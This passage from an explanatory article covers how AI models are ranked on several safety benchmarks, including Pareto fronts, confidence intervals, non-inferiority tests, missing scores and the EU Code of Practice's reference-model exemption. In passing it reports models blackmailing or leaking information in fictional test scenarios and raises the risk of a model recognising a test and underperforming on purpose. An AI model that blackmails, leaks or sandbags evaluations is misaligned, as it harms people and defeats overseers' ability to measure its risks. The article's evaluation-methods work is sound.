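Capability can create a conflict between two scores if it raises one and lowers the other. In a group of about twenty models, those with more knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks in a simulated shop (a correlation of +0.60), but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and safety). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models. The data are too noisy to show that it really changed, but a firm that relied on the −0.44 figure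 would have been too confident in the trade-off.

Capability is only part of the explanation. In one group of models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%.

AgentHarm counts an agent that tries to do harm and fails as safe, which could make it especially vulnerable to this problem. But after adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test in which models faced harmful requests written as jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm captures some of that tendency, but not that it measures safety in general. None of the three benchmarks' scores helped to predict task success after adjusting for knowledge, though the study could reliably have detected only a fairly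 strong link.

### Twenty-six small models

Capability can also make evaluations agree for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five test suites on 26 small open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests grade answers to unsafe prompts, while BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias.

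An automated judge gave a response 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was a safe refusal and 0.5 if it was neither. (SALAD-Bench doesn't use this scale, so Shaik and colleagues converted its results.) Small models often produce irrelevant or nonsensical text. The correct label is then 0.5, but it shows only that the model couldn't handle the question. GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, got 0.5 on 69% of AirBench prompts and 86% of HarmBench prompts.

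Shaik and colleagues publish detailed results for AirBench, SALAD-Bench and HarmBench. On the average scores for these suites, only three of the 26 models are on the front, compared with an expected 8.2 if the scores were unrelated. One of the three, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, dominates all 23 models that are not on the front. This result, which looks unusually clear, depends on how the ambiguous responses are counted, as these new calculations from the published figures show.

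| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Models on the front |
|---|---|
| Half credit, as published | Qwen 2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2-2B, StableLM 2-1.6B |
| Counted as harmful | Qwen 2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2-2B |
| Counted as safe | GPT-2 Small, OPT-125M, Gemma 2-2B, Gemma 3-1B |
| Average score reduced in proportion to ambiguity | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |

If ambiguous responses count as safe, Qwen 2.5-1.5B drops off the front because Gemma 3-1B dominates it. The two smallest of the 26 models, GPT-2 Small and OPT-125M, are on the front because they rarely produce anything coherent enough to be harmful. Like the judge that calls everything harmless, they get excellent scores without being able to do the task, which is a problem for a firm that needs a working assistant.

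The last row uses a correction that Shaik and colleagues propose, which multiplies the average score by the share of unambiguous responses. The correction favors models whose responses are easy to classify, even when those responses are harmful. A model that refused half the prompts and complied with the other half would keep its score of 0.5, while one that gave only harmless nonsense would fall from 0.5 to zero. Shaik and colleagues offer the correction as a diagnostic rather than a measure of safety. They also recommend reporting the share of ambiguous responses separately, which gives a buyer more information.

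The ambiguous labels were more common when responses were less fluent or less relevant to the prompt, and less common for models trained to follow instructions. Shaik and colleagues trained a classifier on such features using 20 of the models, then tested it on the other six. It distinguished ambiguous from clear responses with a balanced accuracy of about 80% on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench.

Changing the judge also mattered most when responses were ambiguous. On a subset of 16 models, two AI judges gave the same label to 75% of HarmBench responses. On only 4%, one judge labeled the response harmful and the other labeled it safe. Most of their disagreements were about whether a response was ambiguous. Depending on how ambiguous responses were counted, a model's HarmBench rank varied by an average of 7.4 places with one judge and 4.5 with the other. On Simple Safety Tests, where the prompts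 are short and few responses were ambiguous, it varied by about one place with either judge.

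## Measurement error and missing results

The fronts so far make no allowance for measurement error. Li and colleagues ran only 50 AgentHarm tasks per model, so one more failure moves a score by two points, and a different choice of tasks could have changed which models dominate others.

### Counting overlapping intervals as ties

Li and colleagues publish a 95% confidence interval with each score, a range that allows for chance variation in which cases the model failed. For example, GPT-5.4's AgentHarm score of 4% has an interval from 1% to 13%. A simple way to account for this variation in the ranking is to call two scores tied when their intervals overlap. One model then dominates another if its interval is entirely below the other's on at least one benchmark and not entirely above it on any.

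The table applies this rule to the scores as published, including the AgentDojo column that is probably reversed. It leaves out InjecAgent, where all eleven intervals overlap, and four models that are on neither front.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench | Front, exact scores | Front, overlaps as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1–13 | 43–56 | 26–47 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2–16 | 98–100 | 6–20 | yes | yes |
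| GPT-OSS-20B | 2–16 | 49–61 | 23–43 | yes | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4–21 | 44–57 | 29–50 | no | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 1–13 | 98–100 | 16–34 | yes | no |
| GLM-5.1 | 6–24 | 94–99 | 17–35 | yes | no |
| Grok 4.20 | 60–84 | 34–46 | 56–76 | yes | no |

Three models leave the front and one joins it. Grok drops out because its lead over Qwen 3.5 Plus on AgentDojo now counts as a tie, and it is still clearly worse on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. GPT-OSS-120B joins because the small differences that put it behind Qwen 3.5 Plus also count as ties.

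Of the 46 pairs that are incomparable on exact scores, only 13 have a clear win on each side. The other 33 apparent conflicts depend on at least one difference that could be due to chance.

If the AgentDojo column is reversed, the front under this rule consists of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1.

### Why overlap is a crude rule

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally safe. On ODCV-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 24% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 33%. Their intervals overlap, so the rule ignores GPT-5.4's advantage, and GPT-OSS-20B dominates it because of the published AgentDojo scores. But a 95% interval for the difference between the two ODCV-Bench scores runs from GPT-5.4 being about 23 points safer to its being 5 points less safe, so the data don't rule out a large advantage. The rule also rewards poor testing, since an evaluator could erase a rival's advantage by running fewer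 cases, which widens the intervals.

The rule can also miss differences that the data support. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 have overlapping ODCV-Bench intervals, but the interval for the difference in their scores runs from about 1 to 25 points in Claude's favour. With AgentDojo reversed, counting that difference would mean that Claude dominates GLM-5.1, which would remove GLM-5.1 from the front.

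It is better to test the difference itself. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) makes a similar point about a multilingual benchmark with two competing answer keys. A gap between two sets of labels can be significant under one key but not the other even if the key doesn't matter, so the study tested the change in the gap directly. Switching keys changed the gap by 2.95 points, with an interval from 1.97 to 3.87.

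When both models have answered the same questions, a paired test is usually more precise, because it compares them question by question. It requires the result for each question as well as the percentages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free program that takes a table of these results and calculates the difference, its interval and a paired test. Chandrahas also warns that when a model samples its answers at random, its score can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

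Testing many differences can also produce false positives. Comparing every pair of 11 models on four benchmarks takes 220 tests, so at the usual 5% level about 11 differences would look significant even if all the models were equally safe. Chandrahas's program includes corrections for this.

Overlap isn't transitive either. On AgentDojo, Grok's interval overlaps Qwen 3.5 Plus's, and Qwen 3.5 Plus's overlaps GPT-OSS-20B's, but Grok's and GPT-OSS-20B's don't overlap. A fixed tolerance has the same defect, and it can produce a cycle. Take three invented models with scores on three evaluations, and treat differences of up to five points as ties:

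| Model | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0 |

A beats B by eight points on the first evaluation and trails by four on the others, which is within the tolerance, so A dominates B. In the same way, B dominates C, and C dominates A. Every model is dominated, so the front is empty. A tolerance is therefore safer for comparing two models than for sorting a whole group into fronts.

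Such intervals do not cover systematic errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge every model's AgentHarm results, including its own, and they acknowledge that this could bias its score. Running more tasks would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

### Testing whether a model is no worse than another

A sounder method is a non-inferiority test. The tester assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise, rather than assuming that the two models are equal until the data show a difference. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test for comparing a candidate model with a reference.

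Suppose models A and B score a and b on an evaluation, and let δ be the tolerance. A passes if

(a − b) + z × SE < δ,

where SE is the standard error of the difference and z sets how strict the test is (1.96 allows a 2.5% chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly δ). In words, even the unfavourable end of the interval for the difference must lie within the tolerance. Small samples now make it harder to pass, which removes the reward for poor testing.

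The tester should fix the tolerance before seeing the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two percentage points for accuracy and advises a smaller tolerance where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. It also notes that two points was about the smallest margin its data could support. A difference can be real and still lie within the tolerance. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of twelve models performed detectably differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside a ten-point margin. (The European rule in the next section also allows for a margin of error.)

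To support a claim that A dominates B, A must pass this test on every evaluation and be shown to be better on at least one. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for image generators. A training method counts as non-inferior only if it stays within the margin on both benchmarks, and the study separately reports any benchmark where the method is strictly better.

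Requiring a pass on every evaluation doesn't increase the risk of a false pass. Suppose A really is unacceptably worse at resisting hijacking. To pass overall, it must pass the hijacking test, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%, however many other tests there are. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) relies on this argument when it requires a model to pass several comparisons at once. The second half of the claim, that A is better on at least one evaluation, does need a correction for multiple tests, because A gets several chances to meet it.

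With this method, the small benchmarks in the worked ranking support few firm conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed three of 50 AgentHarm tasks, but their true failure rates could differ by about ten points in either direction. To conclude that Claude dominates Gemini, a firm would have to accept a tolerance of roughly that size, even though Claude is 33 points better on ODCV-Bench.

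Suppose instead that the firm wants a tolerance of five points and a 90% chance of passing a model that is exactly as safe as the reference. If both models fail 6% of AgentHarm tasks, the firm needs about 470 tasks per model, more than four times the benchmark's 110 basic tasks. On ODCV-Bench, where a typical model fails about a third of its runs, the firm needs about 1,860 runs, compared with the 80 or so available. Testing both models on the same cases could reduce these numbers if the models tend to fail the same cases.

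Scores can also drift. If a firm replaces its model ten times and lets each new model score up to two points worse than the last, the tenth replacement could score twenty points worse than the original. The firm can prevent this by comparing every candidate with the same reference profile.

### How adding evaluations makes a pass harder

The price of requiring success everywhere is that good models often fail. The power of a test is its chance of passing a model that deserves to pass. If a model has a 90% chance on each of several independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each test:

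| Evaluations | Chance of passing all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |

Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty. A migraine drug may have to relieve pain, nausea, and sensitivity to light and to sound. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, by Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, calculates that if four tests each have 80% power, the power to pass all four is 41% when the tests are independent and 66% when the correlation between them is 0.8. Restoring 80% power requires 62% more patients in the first case and 32% more in the second.

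Safety benchmarks are usually closer to the first case. Results in a drug test are correlated because the same patients supply all the measurements, so an unusually healthy group improves every result. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench use different tasks, so a lucky score on one does not change the chance of a lucky score on the other. This is true even if models that are safer on one benchmark also tend to be safer on the other.

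Offen and colleagues recommend requiring fewer measures where possible, and otherwise making each test slightly more lenient. More lenient tests are less attractive for safety because they raise the chance of accepting a model that is unacceptably worse on one evaluation. Choosing a few important evaluations and running many cases of each avoids that added risk.

A failed test doesn't show that the new model is worse. When there are too few cases, a pair of models is often better described as "unresolved" than "incomparable", because more data could still show that one dominates the other.

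### Fronts based on every result, not just averages

A percentage score discards information. The ODCV-Bench score, for example, records only whether a violation's severity rating reaches 3. Averaging the ratings would use more information, but it would give the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 3 to 4.

Generalized stochastic dominance compares all the results without that assumption. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The method is meant to handle three problems at once: quality measures can conflict on a single data set, the order of two classifiers can change between data sets, and the available data sets are only a sample. It leaves two classifiers incomparable when the evidence is unclear.

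Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used the method to test whether human writing still adds anything to what a language model can produce. They compared six continuations of each of 50 opening passages from Wikipedia and Wikinews collections. One was the original human text, and the model Qwen 2.5-7B wrote the other five, each with a different procedure for choosing the next word. Each continuation received an automatic score, Q\*Text, which combines coherence, variety and predictability, and a rating from 1 to 5 from each of two of the researchers, who didn't know where the texts came from. The size of a difference is meaningful for Q\*Text, but only the order matters for the ratings.

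The method then works as follows:

1. Treat one text as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on all three results. This is close to ordinary dominance, applied to single texts.
2. Compare the sizes of improvements where the scales allow it. One improvement is at least as large as another if it gains at least as much on Q\*Text and, on each human rating, starts no higher and ends no lower. Going from (0.2, 2, 2) to (0.8, 4, 4) is therefore at least as large an improvement as going from (0.4, 3, 3) to (0.6, 3, 4).
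3. Consider every possible way of giving each text a single value that respects the first two steps.
4. Say that one writing method dominates another if its average value is at least as high under every one of these ways.
5. Put on the front every method that no other method strictly dominates.

If differences were meaningful on all three scales and every combination of results were possible, the permitted ways of valuing texts would be exactly the weighted sums with no negative weights. The rule would then reduce to comparing the three averages, as ordinary Pareto ranking does. Unlike ordinary Pareto ranking, the rule also properly handles ratings whose steps may be unequal.

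So far this describes only the 300 texts. To draw a conclusion about such texts in general, Garces Arias and colleagues tested the human text against each of the five machine procedures, repeatedly reshuffling the data to see what chance alone would produce. As before, the human text counts as being on the front only if all five tests succeed, and all five did at the 5% level.

The conclusion is modest, because being on the front means only that none of the five procedures dominates human writing. It is also fragile. Garces Arias and colleagues calculated how many of the 50 passages could come from an arbitrary other source before the result lost significance. Four of the five tests remain significant with at most one such passage, so the same limit applies to the overall result.

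Applied to safety scores, the method needs a result on every measure for every response. It would suit an evaluation that grades each response for severity, honesty and usefulness. It can't combine AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench case by case, because no single case has a result on both.

Grading the same responses in several ways also shows whether a model's failures overlap. Suppose two models each give harmful advice in 10% of responses and misleading advice in 10%. Their averages are identical, but if these are the same responses in the first model and different ones in the second, the second gives twice as many users a bad answer. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that takes such overlaps into account. The test also measures how far one model is from dominating another, on a scale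 from 0 to 1, so a tester can accept "almost" dominance below a chosen threshold.

### When developers learn from the published scores

Scores can also be too good because developers have used the test before. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer who sees each submitted model's score can submit many variants and build on the ones that do well, which partly selects for luck on those particular questions.

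A leaderboard with a single score can limit how much it reveals about its hidden questions by announcing only clear new records, since most submissions then reveal nothing. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when users can weight several scores as they like. Suppose three models are submitted in order, with score vectors (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The second model beats the first if the first score gets three quarters of the weight, and the third beats both if only the first score counts. Each model sets a new record under some weighting, so the leaderboard publishes every result and each one reveals something about the hidden questions.

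They calculate how many test questions a benchmark needs to keep its best scores accurate, in the worst case, after k submissions. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions grows in proportion to log k, so a hundred times as many submissions require a fixed number of extra questions. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, the number of questions grows in proportion to √k, and a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as many questions.

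Allouah and Duchi also attacked four existing benchmarks of general ability. They built thousands of systems that each used a random rule to choose which of two real models answered each question. A majority vote among the high-scoring systems then determined the final system's answers. The table shows how often this final system had the best average on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

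| Benchmark | Developer sees non-dominated score vectors | Developer sees only record averages |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |

The final system never had the best average on the fresh questions. The false wins on HELM Capabilities fell to 67% and 8% when a result was published only if it beat every earlier one by more than half a point under at least one weighting. Larger margins reduce false wins further but can also hide real improvements.

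This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. As a simple precaution, a buyer can still keep some test cases private and use them only for the final choice.

### Comparing models with missing scores

The worked ranking left out a twelfth model, Llama 4 Maverick, because access limits prevented Li and colleagues from completing AgentHarm on it. The model scored 92 on AgentDojo, 42 on InjecAgent and 16 on ODCV-Bench.

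In ParetoFuse, the galaxy search, Oh and colleagues handle such gaps by judging dominance only on the kinds of data that both galaxies have. Under this rule Llama is on the published front, even though it is by far the worst model on InjecAgent. Only Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower ODCV-Bench score, and its published AgentDojo score is worse than Llama's. The missing AgentHarm result could not change this, whatever the score.

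With AgentDojo reversed, Claude is better on all three shared benchmarks, and Llama belongs on the front only if its missing AgentHarm score would be below Claude's 6%.

Comparing only shared scores has a serious flaw, which Khalefa, Mokbel and Levandoski (2008), in *Skyline Query Processing for Incomplete Data*, demonstrated for database searches. Take three invented models:

| Model | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 |
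|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | missing | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | missing |
| C | missing | 2 | 1 |

A and B share only the first evaluation, where A is better, so A dominates B. B and C share only the second, where B is better, so B dominates C. C and A share only the third, where C is better, so C dominates A. As with the tolerance, every model is dominated, so the front is empty. The three claims can't all be true of the complete scores, because dominance between complete score vectors never forms a cycle.

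The rule also rewards developers for hiding bad results. If Grok's developer had published only its AgentDojo score of 40, the lowest in the table, Grok would dominate every other model and be the only one on the front.

### Ways to fill the gaps

The simplest alternative is to discard models or evaluations with missing results. *Skyline Queries Over Incomplete Data Streams (Technical Report)* (2019) points out that discarding models can bias the front. A buyer may also need to know about a discarded model. Discarding an evaluation loses information about the other models. Without AgentHarm, Claude would dominate GPT-5.4, which would no longer be on the published front.

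A tester could instead give each missing result the least safe possible score. All the score vectors are then complete, so cycles can't occur. Khalefa and colleagues show that, apart from ties, any model that was non-dominated on shared scores remains non-dominated. Other models may also join the front. In the invented example, the front was empty and now contains all three models.

Assuming the worst about missing scores also removes most of the reward for hiding results. If Grok had only an AgentDojo score, it would dominate no other model, because it would be given the worst possible scores on the other three benchmarks. But it would still be on the Pareto front, since it would have the best AgentDojo score.

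Considering every value the missing score could take is more informative. A model is certainly on the Pareto front if every possible value keeps it there, and possibly on the front if some values do. The table compares the methods.

| Treatment of gaps | Invented models A, B and C | Llama, as published | Llama, AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare shared scores only | none on the front | on the front | off the front |
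| Discard incomplete evaluations | no evaluations left | on the front | off the front |
| Assume the worst score | all on the front | on the front | off the front |
| Assume the best score | all on the front | on the front | on the front |
| Consider every possible score | each possibly on the front | certainly on the front | possibly on the front |

The method in the 2019 report on data streams estimates each missing value from the available data, then keeps the items whose probability of being non-dominated exceeds a chosen threshold. This works well only if the known scores predict the missing ones. Llama does badly on InjecAgent and well on ODCV-Bench, so it is hard to predict from those scores how it would do on AgentHarm. If a tester has access to the model, running the missing evaluation is better than using any of these methods.

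Measurement error and missing scores can also interact. If overlapping intervals count as ties, GPT-OSS-20B dominates Llama on the three published benchmarks they share. Llama would still be dominated even with a perfect result on 50 AgentHarm tasks, because its interval would reach 7% and overlap GPT-OSS-20B's.

### When most of the scores are missing

Public scores have far larger gaps than this. For *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible combinations. If developers had chosen benchmarks at random, a pair of models would share fewer than two benchmarks on average. The real figure is higher because some benchmarks are more popular than others, but a Pareto front based on shared scores would still rest on little evidence.

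Lin and Lin estimate a single ability for each model instead. They fit a curve to each benchmark to allow for its difficulty, so a model isn't penalized for reporting only hard tests. To see whether it was better to use ten well-known benchmarks or everything available, they compared the rankings from each set with rankings on benchmarks they had held back. The average rank correlation was 0.804 with the ten benchmarks and 0.839 with the full collection. But when they removed 38 benchmarks on which developers might have used different test settings, a similar gain shrank to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant.

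Using all the available scores risks counting the same evidence several times. When Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63. Exact copies don't change a Pareto ranking, because a copy favours the same model as the original.

Missing scores distort the correction, however. If a benchmark and its four copies each get a fifth of the normal weight, that kind of test gets only a fifth of its intended weight for a model that has a score on the original alone. When models had scores for only a quarter of the copies, the correction made the rankings slightly less stable than equal weights did. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it has scores for solved this. Models then moved an average of 0.15 places, compared with 0.68 under equal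 weights.

A single ability score can be estimated from incomplete results by assuming that doing well on one benchmark is evidence of doing well on others. Lin and Lin caution that a ranking can predict held-out results well on average but still miss a model's particular strengths, and that the results developers don't report may differ from those they do. Both cautions matter more for safety scores, because safety evaluations often conflict and developers have an obvious reason to leave out bad results.

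## A European rule that compares a new model with a safe reference model

A developer often needs to know only whether a new model is at least as safe as one already in use. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, lets a developer skip some of the usual checks, including evaluation by outsiders, if its new model is no more dangerous than a suitable older one.

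The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule. That chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

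### The three conditions

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rule in the chapter's second appendix. A developer applies it separately to each systemic risk. Developers must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For a given risk, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

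1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within "a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

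The second condition is part of a dominance test against a single reference model, with a tolerance, although the Code doesn't call it that. The new model must be no worse than the reference on any benchmark, within the tolerance, but full dominance would also require it to be better on at least one. A model with identical scores therefore passes.

Lower scores are safer here because the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, states this explicitly and suggests tests that include a virology exam and a set of hacking challenges. A new flagship model that is clearly better than its predecessor at biology or hacking would fail the comparison for that risk. The rule is more useful for a cheaper or more specialized model that is still large enough for the chapter to cover.

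A model could also score low by recognizing the test and deliberately underperforming, so Samwald and colleagues require developers to use testing methods that minimize this risk.

The other two conditions cover dangers that the benchmarks may miss. A new model might answer biology questions no better than the old one but be able to operate laboratory equipment, which would create a new way to cause harm. Or it might have the same knowledge but weaker safeguards. Tendencies such as deceiving users also come under the third condition, which involves no scores.

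### Which models can be references

A model can be a safe reference for a given risk if it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office (the EU body that oversees the Code) has received a report on it. Models already on the market when the chapter came out don't need this assessment. They include GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which CSET gives as examples of models with systemic risk. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

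The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that developers know enough about their own models, and about other models when they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model would rarely qualify, so most developers will have to use their own earlier models.

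### One model that passes and one that fails

Suppose Fir is an approved reference for chemical and biological risks, and its developer wants the status for two new models, Ginkgo and Hazel. All three models and their scores are invented. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the developer treats an increase of up to one percentage point as negligible.

| Model | Virology | Laboratory methods | Chemistry | Average | Result |
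|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir (reference) | 40 | 55 | 60 | 51.7 | – |
| Ginkgo | 38 | 56 | 52 | 48.7 | pass |
| Hazel | 25 | 40 | 66 | 43.7 | fail |

Ginkgo scores one point higher than Fir on laboratory methods, which is within the tolerance, and lower on the other two benchmarks. If it also meets the other two conditions, it counts as similarly safe or safer. Hazel scores much lower than Fir on virology and laboratory methods, but it fails because its chemistry score is six points higher. Hazel has the lowest average of the three models, so an equally weighted score would have ranked it safest.

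### Why one reference gives a yes or a no

On exact scores, all three models are on the Pareto front because each is incomparable with the other two. The European test still gives a clear result for both new models, because a model fails if it remains incomparable with the reference after allowing for the tolerance.

The test also needs fewer comparisons. Ten new models require ten comparisons with the reference, while a full ranking of all eleven requires 55. Adding or withdrawing a new model can't change another's result, whereas Cedar would have moved to the first front if Birch had left the market. But the test doesn't rank the models that pass, or distinguish a model that fails narrowly on one benchmark from one that is worse on every benchmark.

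Counting incomparable models as fails is reasonable here because a developer whose model fails can still release it after completing the skipped checks, provided the risks are acceptable. If failing meant a ban, blocking Hazel over one chemistry score would be harder to justify.

The rule doesn't require a developer to use the same reference model for every risk. Suppose one approved model scores 50 on hacking and 20 on biology, and another scores 20 on hacking and 50 on biology. A new model that scores 50 on both matches the first on hacking and the second on biology, so it can pass for both risks even though both approved models dominate it. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring developers to judge a model's overall risk as well as each risk separately.

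Another rule in the chapter compares a model with one other model. A developer is exempt from the chapter's security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft and unauthorized release, if its model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Samwald and colleagues don't explain how to judge a model that is weaker than the downloadable model at most things but better at hacking. Under a dominance test, the two models would be incomparable, and the developer wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

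### What the developer can skip

| Normal requirement | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | For each risk on which the model has the status |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model has the status |
| A new report to the AI Office every six months for the most capable models | Only if the model has the status for every identified risk |
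| A published summary of the model's report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | If the model has the status (the Code doesn't specify for how many risks) |

The exemption from external evaluation could save considerable time, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. It also removes the requirement to give outside evaluators access, after release, to the model's written reasoning, where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

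The developer must still assess the new model itself and send the AI Office a report explaining why the model and its reference qualify. METR's template also allows the developer to run lighter evaluations of its own, though none of the four exemptions covers these.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

The developer chooses the benchmarks, and each additional one is another chance to fail, so the developer has an incentive to use fewer. A ranking of many models creates the opposite incentive, because adding an evaluation can help a model reach the Pareto front and almost never removes it.

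Merging benchmarks also makes passing easier. If Hazel's developer averaged laboratory methods and chemistry into one score, Hazel would get 53 against Fir's 57.5. Hazel's virology score is also lower than Fir's, so Hazel would pass without any change to the model.

The AI Office can check some of these choices. The developer's report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so leaving out Hazel's separate chemistry score would breach the Code. But the report can't include results from a revealing test that the developer never ran.

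For some risks, few suitable benchmarks exist. METR suggests four benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, but for harmful manipulation it suggests only two studies of persuasion. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address many manipulation risks than testing models beforehand. If a developer found no relevant benchmark, the second condition would not exclude any model, and the decision would depend on the other two conditions.

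### How large is a negligible difference?

Samwald and colleagues give no number, and they allow developers to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk. Hazel's developer could argue that six extra points in chemistry are minor because Hazel knows little about laboratory methods. METR warns that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real-world harm, so such an argument would be hard to prove or refute.

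Another provision makes the test stricter. Developers must allow for measurement errors and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If c is the new model's score, r the reference's, δ the tolerance and μ the safety margin, one way to combine them is to require

c + μ ≤ r + δ

on every benchmark. Ginkgo's laboratory score is one point above Fir's and the tolerance is also one point, so any safety margin above zero would make it fail. With a margin larger than the tolerance, even an exact copy of Fir would fail. That would make little sense in a rule meant to admit similarly safe models. It would be more workable to tie the safety margin to the uncertainty in the measured difference, as the non-inferiority test in the previous section does.

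Leaving these choices to developers requires some trust in their procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticizes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### Can small increases add up?

The Code doesn't require developers to keep using the original reference model, so the gradual drift described in the previous section is a risk here too. The Code may still prevent this drift, depending on what it means for a reference model to have completed the full assessment.

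One reading is that a model exempt from external evaluation has still completed the assessment, because the requirement for external evaluation itself exempts such models. That model could then serve as the next reference model, and a long chain of models could go without external evaluation.

The other reading is that a model that skipped external evaluation hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't be a reference. The wording gives this some support, because when a reference loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts of the full systemic risk assessment" for the model that relied on it. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This reading would limit accumulation, because every new model would need a reference that had been through the complete process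 or was already on the market in July 2025. It seems closer to the rule's purpose, but the text doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

Even on the first reading, the increases can't continue indefinitely, because every model must still meet the developer's criteria for acceptable risk. For the four risks that developers must always consider, these criteria include measurable capability levels called tiers, and the model must be below at least one of them. Suppose the next tier in the invented example begins at 75% on chemistry, and each new model scores two points higher than the last. Starting from Fir's 60%, seven successive models could stay below the tier, the last scoring 74%. If the developer treated two points as negligible each time, all seven could skip external evaluation for that risk. The tier would limit the total increase only if the developer's own tests measured it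 correctly. Developers can also revise their tiers, although they must record and explain any changes.

If a model loses its status as a safe reference, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps skipped for the new model. The new model can keep its exemptions during that time, but the developer must act sooner if the new model's own risks are no longer acceptable.

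### Use of the rule by late 2026

OpenAI published its procedures for complying with the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in May. Under the framework, the company will not consider a six-monthly report update necessary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The framework doesn't repeat the Code's requirement that the model have this status for every identified risk, and it doesn't name any model that has used the exemption. OpenAI's July statement on European regulation, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), describes the company's support for the Code but doesn't mention the exemption.

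A developer could use the exemption without the public finding out, because it sends its justification to the AI Office and may not have to publish a summary.

The rule itself appears unchanged. In September 2026, the European Commission's page still presented the July 2025 Code and mentioned no revision.

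## Choosing among models that do not dominate each other

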